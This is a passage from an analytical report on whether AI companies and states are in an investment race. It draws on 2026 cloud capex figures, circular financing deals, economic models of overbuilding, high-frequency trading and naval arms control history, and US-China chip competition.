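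The security race may also give companies a reason to keep buying AI. A better model can lower attackers' costs and give defenders a reason to pay for the same model. OpenAI offers approved security users monitored access to a less restricted version of GPT-6.2, and Anthropic has launched a code-review product that costs $15 to $20 per review. BCG found that security chiefs slightly prefer the leading AI developers to established security companies when buying security tools with built-in AI.

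The surveys do not show how much of this money reaches AI developers, and the amount could be small. A company that ran a test like the institute's every day, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168, would spend about $61,000 a year. Many security engineers earn more than that. At Breunig's $12,500 per run, daily tests would have cost about $4.6 million a year. If the cost of a successful search keeps falling, defenders could search far more often without adding much to AI developers' revenue.

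## What company accounts show about the motive to spend

Security budgets are small beside what the largest technology companies spend on data centres and chips. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Fear of falling behind could explain spending on that scale, but so could demand for more computing power than the companies can supply. The accounts show what the companies spent and sold, but not what they would have spent without rivals, so evidence on motive has to come from executives' statements and from companies that behaved differently.

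### Where the money comes from

Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after running its business and paying for its capital projects.

| Company | Capex, third quarter | Change in a year | Expected capex, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | 220 | Negative |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | +114% | 195–205 | Negative |
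| Microsoft | 45.2 | About +30% | 170 | Positive |
| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | 135–145 | Negative |

Altogether, the four expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, up from about $640 billion planned in January. Some of that has little to do with AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of its total. Microsoft's reported spending will grow more slowly than the capacity it pays for because of an accounting change. In July, it began to assume that its data centres would last 25 years instead of 15, which turns many future leases into a type that doesn't count as capex.

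The companies used to fund their building easily from profits. Their combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Alphabet's businesses generated $42.3 billion of cash in the third quarter, while it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment. To cover the gap, Alphabet raised $28.7 billion by selling notes, a form of debt, and $12.4 billion by selling new shares, and it bought back none of its stock.

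AI companies raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, according to *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026). They also owe about $200 billion to private credit funds, which lend to companies without going through a bank or the bond market. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) found that these funds charge AI companies almost the same interest margin as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.1. Lenders thus seem to regard AI companies as ordinary risks, while shareholders have paid prices that make sense only if profits grow enormously, so one of the two groups may well be wrong.

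Contracts for future years are larger still. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). These cover chips, servers, electricity and some things unrelated to AI, such as video rights. Alphabet had also signed $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet begun, and guaranteed up to $98.5 billion of other companies' data-centre and power-equipment costs.

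Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing on November 2, 2026, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, it would take about 13 years of revenue to match the commitments, so they only make sense if Anthropic expects to keep growing fast.

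Such contracts raise the cost of stopping. Anthropic has agreed to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the computers, according to *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). If Anthropic paused the training of a new model, it would save nothing on that contract, though it could use the computers to serve existing customers if it had enough of them to fill the capacity. But we can't tell from the contract why Anthropic signed it. A company that feared a shortage of computing power would want to reserve capacity early even if it had no competitors.

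### Circular financing

In November 2025 Microsoft also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed at the same time to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. This circular financing, described earlier, can make demand look stronger than it is.

If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, and the laboratory spends it all on the cloud company's computers, the cloud company can report $10 billion of revenue although no money has come from outside the two companies. If the laboratory then uses the computers to earn $15 billion from its own customers, the investment has only brought forward a sale that those customers eventually paid for. If it earns $3 billion, the investor's own money funded most of the apparent demand. The laboratory's revenue from outsiders is therefore the figure to check.

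Anthropic passes that check for now. Its third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, and its operating loss was $567 million, so its customers paid for about 97% of its operating costs. In that sense, most of the computing power it used in 2026 was a response to real demand. To meet its commitments for later years, it will need customers it doesn't yet have.

Circular deals also affect the investors' reported profits. Amazon earned $30.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, including $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its investments in Anthropic (Amazon, 2026), so that profit is a poor measure of the return on its data centres. Microsoft gained $3.2 billion on its Anthropic stake in the following quarter. Such gains can reverse. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter, after gaining more than $10 billion a year earlier.

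Deals with AI laboratories make up a larger share of the biggest cloud companies' unfilled orders than of their current sales. Anthropic's minimum payments to Microsoft, spread evenly, come to about $6.9 billion a year, or 5% of Azure's current revenue. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported $678 billion of unfilled orders, 84% more than a year earlier. Excluding OpenAI, in which Microsoft owns a large stake, the increase was 25%, so OpenAI accounts for at least $217 billion of the total, or almost a third. But nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than the leading model developers.

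### What executives say they fear

Executives have said openly that they would rather build too much than too little. In July 2024, an analyst asked Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whether the company might end up with more computing power than it needed. According to Fierce Network, he replied that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". He added, in remarks quoted by the NZ Herald, that failing to invest enough to be in front had "a much more significant downside". Alphabet had spent $13.2 billion on capital projects in the previous quarter, about a fourth of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026.

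In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, accepted that AI might be a bubble. He said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that he thought "the risk is higher on the other side", according to Molla, in *Zuckerberg*. He worried that Meta would build too slowly and that superintelligence would arrive sooner than the company had planned for. Meta had recently committed at least $600 billion to data centres and its other American operations through 2028, Fortune (2025) reported.

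These remarks fit a race, but a company without rivals could also have made them. Operations researchers study this choice as the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who has to buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose a company has to order computing capacity when demand could be anywhere from $50 billion to $150 billion, with every amount equally likely. Each dollar of unused capacity costs it $1, and each dollar of unmet demand costs it $4 in lost business. The company should order $130 billion of capacity, because at that point the next dollar has an 80% chance of sitting idle, and an 80% chance of losing $1 balances a 20% chance of losing $4.

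On average, $32 billion of that capacity goes unused and only $2 billion of demand goes unmet. The order is the company's best choice, even though it looks like overbuilding, because a shortage costs more than a surplus. If the two cost the same, the company would order $100 billion.

Whether there is a race depends on why a shortage costs $4. If customers who can't get capacity give up on a useful project, the loss has nothing to do with competitors. But if they move to a competitor for good, the loss comes from competition, and an agreement by all the companies to build less would lower it because customers would have nowhere better to go. On the 2024 call, Pichai gave a competitive reason for spending, the danger of not being in front. He also said that surplus computers have long lives and that Google could use them elsewhere in its business, which makes overbuilding cheap for Google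 whatever its rivals do.

In more recent statements, executives put less emphasis on rivals. On Amazon's October 2026 call, quoted by Fitzgerald, chief executive Andy Jassy described a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said AWS could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in July that everyone was reading a book about 1873, when a railway-building boom ended in a financial panic. He expected ups and downs but thought the long-term shift was clear.

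Both kinds of statement call for caution because executives make them to shareholders who are deciding whether to sell. Heavy spending sounds unavoidable when executives blame competition and profitable when they point to customers. Zuckerberg's remark that he might waste $200 billion is somewhat more informative than most because it was awkward for him to make.

### The case for demand

Companies can shape sales figures less easily than remarks, and recent figures show fast growth at three cloud businesses that were already very large. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Azure's rose 48% to $33.2 billion (Bishop, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, 2026). AWS grew by 37% in the second quarter, which Amazon (2026) described as its fastest growth in 18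 quarters.

Customers have also ordered far more than the companies can deliver. Alphabet's order backlog was $567.7 billion at the end of September, although $16.8 billion of that came from a contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in July that demand exceeded supply to a "relatively extreme" degree and that Microsoft sold extra capacity almost as soon as it became available. She said in October that supply still fell short. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion that quarter, less than the $50 billion or more it had forecast, partly because other companies delivered capacity late. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which a customer would be unlikely to sign if computing power were easy to find.

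Google Cloud kept 36 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit, up from 24 cents a year earlier. This also suggests that Google isn't building capacity only to match its rivals, because it would then probably have to cut prices to fill that capacity.

But today's profits reflect only a small part of today's spending, because companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it. Alphabet puts about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest into data centres, which last between seven and 40. If the data centres last 20 years on average, the $51.4 billion spent in the third quarter will add about $1.6 billion to its costs in each later quarter. A full year of such spending would add $6.5 billion a quarter, more than half of Google Cloud's current operating profit of $11.1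 billion. Some of that cost would be charged to Search and Google's own research. Even so, revenue has to keep growing quickly to keep margins from falling.

Customer demand explains Meta's spending least well of the four companies. Meta has no cloud business on the scale of the other three, so it doesn't have hundreds of billions of dollars in orders from customers waiting for computing capacity. It told investors in October that Muse, its AI model, would take a lot of computing power to run in the near term. It expects Muse to become profitable once running costs fall by more than 90% and revenue grows. Meta's advertising business also uses AI, which may justify part of the spending. The rest is a bet on a future position in the market, much as Zuckerberg described it.

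Companies that aren't trying to outdo anyone can also overbuild because they misread demand. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson studied cargo shipping between 1976 and 2011. When shipping rates were high, owners ordered many new ships, and the returns on those ships were later poor. The pattern fits a model in which owners expect high demand to last longer than it does and underestimate how many ships their competitors will order in response. Cloud companies that all see the same queue of customers could make the same mistakes. If so, knowing more about one another's plans would reduce their spending, whereas in a true race it might not.

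### If a rival cut back

The two explanations for the spending, a race between companies and customer demand, differ most clearly in what they predict when a rival spends less. In a race, the remaining companies can build less ahead of orders, because they lose fewer customers by being slow. If demand drives the spending, they should build as much as before or more, because the rival's disappointed customers will look for another supplier.

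Even in a pure contest, though, a company would respond only slightly to a modest cut by its rival. In the earlier example of two companies competing for a fixed prize, one company's best reply to a 50% cut by the other was to cut its own spending by only about 8%. A change that small would not show up in accounts where spending grows by 80% to 118% a year.

The reason for the cut also matters. If a company cuts back because its customers are buying less, its rivals' customers are probably buying less too, and all the companies will cut together whether or not they are racing. A fair test needs a cut unrelated to demand, such as one caused by a refused planning application or a late power connection. Late deliveries caused a cut of this kind at Microsoft in 2026, and no other company lowered its forecast in October. But Microsoft reduced its plans for the year by only $5 billion, and its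 three rivals published their own forecasts within about a week of the cut, too soon to have reacted.

### Microsoft slows down

In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data centre capacity in the United States. A month later they reported that it had abandoned projects in the United States and Europe that would have used two gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. They linked the withdrawals partly to Microsoft's decision not to supply some of the computing that OpenAI wanted for training. Microsoft said that it might slow or adjust its plans in some places but would still spend $80 billion on AI data centres that fiscal year.

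Its rivals did not slow down. The same analysts reported that Google took over some of the abandoned capacity abroad and Meta some in the United States. This fits the demand explanation better, though companies racing each other would also want the sites a third had left. OpenAI signed a contract with Oracle worth $300 billion over about five years, according to the Wall Street Journal.

The decision looked like a mistake for a while. In October 2025, Hood told analysts that Microsoft would be short of capacity until at least June 2026. In January 2026, she said that Azure would have grown more than 40% in the previous quarter, instead of 39%, if Microsoft had given it all the newly installed AI chips. Microsoft's shares fell 10% the next day, although investors were also worried about its record capital spending and its dependence on OpenAI.

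CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reported that in October 2025 Nadella defended turning business away, saying he felt better the day after each time Microsoft did so. He objected to demand that came from too few customers and was only for computing power, without storage or other services. OpenAI remained a customer and agreed that same month to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Oracle's shares jumped after its own deal with OpenAI became public, but by December they had fallen more than 40% from their September peak as investors worried about its debts.

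By late 2026 Microsoft looked strong on most measures. Azure's growth rate had risen to 48%, and Microsoft was the only one of the four companies with positive quarterly free cash flow.

Microsoft's position relative to Google had weakened, however. Its share of the four companies' capital spending fell from about 30% to 22% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Over the same year, Azure's lead over Google Cloud in quarterly revenue shrank from about $7.3 billion to $2.5 billion. The two businesses aren't quite alike, because Google Cloud includes office software and sales of complete systems built around Google's own AI chips. And Google may have spent more because it had more customers, in which case the spending didn't cause the growth.

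Slowing down therefore seems to have reduced Microsoft's growth somewhat, without doing it serious or lasting harm. This is weak evidence about what would happen if a company stopped spending, because Microsoft gave up only some projects. Its total capex kept rising, and it signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars to rent AI computing from smaller companies such as Nebius. Hood said in July 2026 that about two-thirds of Microsoft's spending went on short-lived equipment, mainly chips, and that it could slow this spending if demand changed. As in the earlier models, slowing down is less risky for a company that can reverse it.

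### Apple mostly stays out

Apple spent about $12.7 billion on capital projects in the year to September 2025, roughly what Alphabet spent every three weeks in the third quarter of 2026. Apple had fallen behind in AI by its own standards. In March 2025 it postponed an improved version of Siri that it had already advertised.

Customers kept buying iPhones anyway, and Apple's revenue from them rose by 23% in the last quarter of 2025, to a record of about $85 billion. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next models, including those behind Siri, on Google's Gemini models. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year. At that price, Apple got access to near-frontier models for less than 1% of what Google expected to spend on capital projects in 2026.

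Apple could do this because other companies were racing. Several developers were selling good models, so Apple could choose among them and pay a low price. If they had all held back as Apple did, it would have had much less to buy. Apple's experience shows that one company can profitably stay out of the race while others compete, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone slowed down.

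Apple's case is also a poor guide to the risks for Microsoft or Anthropic. Apple earns most of its money from devices, and a weak assistant is one fault in a phone that people buy for many reasons. A company that sells access to AI models has nothing else to offer when its models fall behind. Apple's customers also replace their phones only every few years, so any who would leave over Siri may not have left yet.

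### How investors react

Share prices might show whether investors think a company has to keep up. In October 2026, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its results, wiping out $500 billion of market value (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon's fell about 7%. Shares in Microsoft, whose capex had grown least and come in below its forecast, rose about 4%. They had also risen 9% in July, which *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) attributed to Azure's growth and steady capex.

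Each company published its capex together with other results that could account for the price moves, so the moves don't establish that investors now reward restraint. Growth in Google's search revenue had slowed from 17% to 12%, when analysts expected 15%, and investors feared that AI was taking business away from search. Amazon's profits and revenue fell short of expectations, while Microsoft's beat them.

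Financial economists deal with this problem by looking for announcements about investment alone. In *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1985), John McConnell and Chris Muscarella found that industrial companies' share prices tended to rise when they announced larger investment budgets and fall when they announced smaller ones. They found no clear reaction for public utilities, whose returns regulators limit. Investors usually regard higher capex as good news, so a fall in a company's share price after it raises capex is more noteworthy if nothing else explains it.

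A company's own share price can't show whether it is in a race or meeting strong demand, because extra investment can be worthwhile in either case. Its rivals' share prices would be better evidence. If Alphabet announced $20 billion of unexpected spending and Microsoft's shares fell, investors probably expected Alphabet to take some of Microsoft's customers. If the shares rose, investors probably saw the announcement as a sign that the whole market was growing. In October 2026, Alphabet and Microsoft reported on the same day and Amazon on the next, so it is hard to separate the reactions to each report.

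### A race that economists have measured

Economists know much more about a smaller race, between high-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and sell shares within tiny fractions of a second. When news changes the value of a share, existing offers to trade stay on the exchange for a moment at the old price. Traders race to accept these offers before whoever posted them can cancel them. The first to accept one makes a profit, and those who arrive slightly later earn nothing.

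Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim examined this contest in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They used records from 2005 to 2011 for two investments that follow the same index of large American companies, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. Whenever one price moved before the other, a fast trader could buy the cheaper investment and sell the more expensive one. In 2005, half of these opportunities lasted longer than 97 milliseconds. By 2011, half were gone within 7 milliseconds. Years of spending had raised the speed a trader needed to win, but the typical profit on each opportunity had hardly changed. One company had spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13.

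Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill then measured the races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). Ordinary market records list only completed trades and standing offers, so they omit traders who arrive too late. The researchers obtained every message traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over about nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. They counted a race whenever several traders tried to trade or cancel orders in the same share at the same price almost simultaneously, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

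There was about one race a minute in a typical large company's shares. Winners usually beat losers by five to ten millionths of a second, and the average race was worth only about £2. But races made up about a fifth of all trading in those shares, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The races cost 0.0042% of the value of all trading, or $4,200 on every $100 million. At that rate, the cost across stock markets worldwide would be about $5 billion a year.

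The $5 billion is an estimate of the prize, and the researchers did not add up what traders spent on cables and computers. It measures the waste only if competition drives traders to spend about as much as they can win, as in the all-pay auction. Extending data from nine weeks in London to the whole world adds more uncertainty. But the estimate is based on observed races with known winners and losers, whereas the BIS figure of 1.5 times the efficient level of AI investment assumes that a race exists.

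AI has no equivalent of the London messages. Accounts record the data centres a company built, but leave out the sites it lost to a higher bidder and the customers who left because it was short of capacity. Cloud companies and model developers hold some of this information. For example, a developer can see which customers stop using its model the week a rival releases a better one, and a cloud company knows which orders it turned down and can often find out where they went. Researchers with such records from several companies could estimate how much business a small lead wins, and so how much of the spending is worthwhile only because rivals spend too.

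They would also need to know how much the extra capacity is worth to its users, who may benefit whatever the builder's motive. By contrast, a pension fund gains nothing when one trader beats another by a few millionths of a second, so nearly all the money spent on that lead is wasted.

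## What the record of rivalry between states shows

The records of arms races between states are less complete than the London exchange's messages, but governments have published military budgets for more than a century. Researchers have used these budgets to test whether states respond to one another's spending. Most of this work starts from a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist who began writing equations for the causes of war during the First World War.

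### The Richardson model

Let *x* and *y* be two countries' arms, measured for example by their yearly military spending. Richardson supposed that they change over time as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The first country arms faster when its rival has more arms (*ky*) and more slowly when its own arms are already a heavy burden (*ax*). The constant *g* stands for its grievances, which would lead it to arm even against an unarmed rival. In the rival's equation, *l*, *b* and *h* correspond to *k*, *a* and *g*.

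Once the first country has fully adjusted, each extra dollar of its rival's arms leads it to hold *k*/*a* dollars more of its own. The rival's reply to a dollar is *l*/*b*. Spending settles if these two replies multiplied together come to less than one, which is the same as

*ab* > *kl*.

A country that spends $1.20 more for every extra dollar its rival spends therefore can't cause a runaway race on its own. Spending still levels off if the rival responds to each extra dollar with less than about 83 cents.

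Suppose grievance pushes each country's budget up by $10 billion a year, the burden of spending pulls it down by 40% of its current level, and the reaction to the rival adds 20% of the rival's budget. Both countries end up spending $50 billion a year, compared with $25 billion if they ignored each other. If the reaction is 30%, both end up at $100 billion. At 50%, the budgets never level off and eventually grow by about 10% a year.

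The reactions that drive a runaway race can also drive disarmament. Suppose the reaction stays at 50%, but the grievance is replaced by goodwill that lowers each budget by $10 billion a year. Two countries that each spend more than $100 billion still race upwards, but two that each spend less keep cutting until they have disarmed. A single joint cut that took both below $100 billion would then end the race.

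Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think" (quoted in Smith, 2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*). The reactions in the model are habits, which may or may not be a government's best response to its rival. Even if the model fit arms spending perfectly, it would show only that governments match each other, not that a government would lose by stopping.

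Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two alliances that went to war in 1914. That spending grew exponentially between 1908 and 1914, which he took as support for the model. But it could have grown that way for other reasons, such as pressure from each country's own arms industry or both sides responding to a third country. Smith calls this an identification problem, and it also arises with the AI companies' accounts.

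### What the tests found

To separate these explanations, economists estimate how a country's spending changes after its rival's does, while allowing for other influences such as national income. Dunne and Smith (2007) reviewed this work in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* and found that the strength of the reaction generally changes over time. They also warned that a study of two countries can mislead if it leaves out other countries that affect them.

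India and Pakistan are the best example of two states steadily reacting to each other's military spending. Their spending fitted the Richardson pattern fairly well from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship then seems to have broken down, at about the time both countries tested nuclear weapons. Even the earlier fit is open to dispute, because a 1994 analysis by Ido Oren that accounted for their hostility found no arms race.

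Greece and Turkey are hostile neighbours that have come close to war several times, but Smith, Sola and Spagnolo (2000), in *The Prisoners' Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, found no sign that either followed the other's military spending. They treated each country as choosing a high or low share of national output for its military every year from 1958 to 1997. If Turkey had played tit for tat, its share would have been high in each year after a high Greek one. The data ruled out tit for tat for both countries and were consistent with each choosing independently. A country with a high share usually kept it the next year whatever its rival did, which suggests political and bureaucratic inertia. However, the shares rarely changed, which left little evidence of what causes a change, so the test could have missed a weak reaction.

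A later study, *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?* (Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith, 2005), did find a long-run link between the two countries' spending, but not the kind that Richardson's model predicts.

*Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009) used data on 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. Military spending by a country's rivals had a small and statistically insignificant effect on its own. Spending by all the countries that mattered to its security, friendly or not, had a clear positive effect in a sample that left out most members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Countries may have been copying their neighbours' latest equipment without feeling threatened by it. According to the study, results for the Cold War itself are ambiguous and depend on how researchers set up the test.

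These results may be weak partly because budgets are a poor measure of the competition. A state can answer an expensive fleet with cheap missiles, and its budget might hardly change. Dunne and Smith think that contests between unlike forces may matter more than those between matched forces, which economists usually study because they are easier to estimate. The tests still count against assuming that one state's budget will rise or fall in step with another's, even when both governments say they are racing, but they don't show that rivals ignore each other.

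### The battleship race that stopped

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan planned battleships larger than any afloat. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American ships, finished or under construction, if the other powers made cuts too. Five countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty on February 6, 1922. It limited the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and battlecruisers.

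| Country | Ratio | Limit in tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 5 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 3 | 315,000 |
| France | 1.67 | 175,000 |
| Italy | 1.67 | 175,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the signatories agreed to build no capital ships for ten years, and after that to build them only as replacements for ships at least 20 years old.

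Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage but accepted 60% once the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their Pacific islands any further. Without strong bases nearby, an American or British fleet would struggle to fight in Japanese waters, so Japan could be safe with fewer ships. In Jervis's terms, the promise increased the advantage of defence. The Americans also bargained well because their codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew Japan would settle for 60%.

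The treaty created no inspectors, but battleships hardly needed them. A battleship took about three years to build, in one of a few large shipyards, and foreign naval officers could see it on the slipway. A government that cheated would have given its rivals years to respond. This mattered because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing lasts more easily when a rival's hidden lead is short. Governments could also see that others had given up their ships. In 1924 the US Navy used the unfinished battleship *Washington* as a target and sank her. A ship's exact weight was harder to check, and Italy and Japan later built cruisers well above the limits they had accepted.

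Navies then competed in cruisers, destroyers and submarines, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, so the main navies began building cruisers close to that maximum size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 tried to limit these ships but failed. France and Italy declined to take part, and Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited all three types for Britain, the United States and Japan. By then a group of Japanese officers known as the Fleet Faction was campaigning against the ratios. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

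The treaty held back the most expensive part of the naval race for about 14 years. The United States and Japan might never have built some of the planned ships anyway, because Congress was reluctant to pay for them and naval spending already took nearly a third of Japan's budget. The case is good evidence that hostile states can keep to a limit on something large, slow to build and easy to count. A similar limit on AI data centres might push companies towards better algorithms, which outsiders cannot count.

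### The United States and China

American officials of both parties describe AI as a race with China. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended pursuing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell both saying that America must beat China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

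The United States has also tried to slow China down. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. In 2023 China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and in 2025 it did the same for several rare earths. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which each side's measures provoke stronger ones from the other.

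Controls of this kind could slow a race or intensify it. In several of the earlier models, rivals try hardest when they are close, so keeping China far behind might reduce spending on both sides. But in Richardson's model, a country with a new grievance arms more. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that China was aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors. The controls probably strengthened that effort but didn't start it, since Beijing had already set targets in 2015 for making its own chips.

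For now the gap in computing power between the United States and China is very large. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and used the amount of heat these could remove to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They then used sales records to infer which Huawei chips were probably installed. They estimated that the site's computing power equals about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or about 3% to 12%. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028, and they found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it.

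One pair of sites can't represent two countries, but chip production supports the same conclusion. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Satellites can monitor data centres somewhat as naval officers monitored shipyards, but with a margin of error that would have been unacceptable for battleships. They also can't show whether a building's chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

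### Would a slowdown hand China the lead?

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, says the United States must keep "a decisive lead in the AI race". The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports that Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, told the same hearing that AI would transform every battlefield and every government. On this view, stopping would do the United States enormous harm, because China would use the time to overtake it.

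How quickly it could do so depends on whether the lead is in computing power or in models. If the United States stopped adding computing power while China doubled its own every year, a 14-to-1 advantage like that of Colossus 2 over Horinger would last almost four years. The lead in models is much shorter. On cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models only four to seven months behind closed ones, and Chinese companies make many of the best open models. American companies could therefore lose first place if they stopped releasing models for a year, even though the country would still be far ahead in computing power. In the moratorium model described earlier, a leader can accept a pause if it still expects to win, so whether the United States could accept one depends largely on which of these advantages decides the contest.

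The lead also depends on policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Washington could lose more of its advantage through such sales than through a short pause. A pause might also slow China, because followers that rely on copying have less to copy if the leader stops. Two critics of the race metaphor point out in Lawfare that others rapidly copy AI knowledge, including by distillation, or training one model on another's answers.

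### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, rejects the assumption behind the American argument. In his essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, he writes that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". He thinks the race to AGI is real but mainly between American companies. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, added that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target and that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted it was close.

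Chinese policy documents mostly support this. In 2017 the government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which alarmed Washington. But its main current plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The plan aims to get factories, hospitals and other users to adopt AI, partly to raise growth as the population ages. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Chinese investment has been smaller as well. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

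Transformer also points out that Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. Washington has not pooled its companies' computing power either, so this is stronger evidence against a race between two government projects than against a race between two countries. Transformer's article is not independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh, since it draws on a paper he co-wrote.

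China might also be holding back because it lacks chips and money. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Chan also cites limited access to computing power and capital, along with Beijing's own priorities, as reasons that China concentrates on efficient models, wide adoption and robots. If scarcity is the main reason, China could start racing once it has the chips, so selling it more would be riskier than if its leaders simply want something else. The published plans don't show which reason matters more, and a government with a secret AGI project would not describe it in a Five-Year Plan.

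The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) takes the opposite view from Ó hÉigeartaigh and describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between the superpowers. They may disagree less than they appear to. China can compete hard for AI's economic and military benefits without trying to be first to AGI, and an American government could have good reason to worry about that competition. But the claim that a short pause would be fatal depends on there being a finishing line, such as AGI, that China is also racing to reach.

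Talking about an AI race might start one. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem set on reaching superintelligence first, and they urge the United States not to provoke it into trying. Provocation could work as it does in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where even a government that would rather not race may do so once it expects its rival to. There is little direct evidence that talk of a race has this effect, but Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after the AI Action Plan came out. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

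### Public money and arguments against regulation

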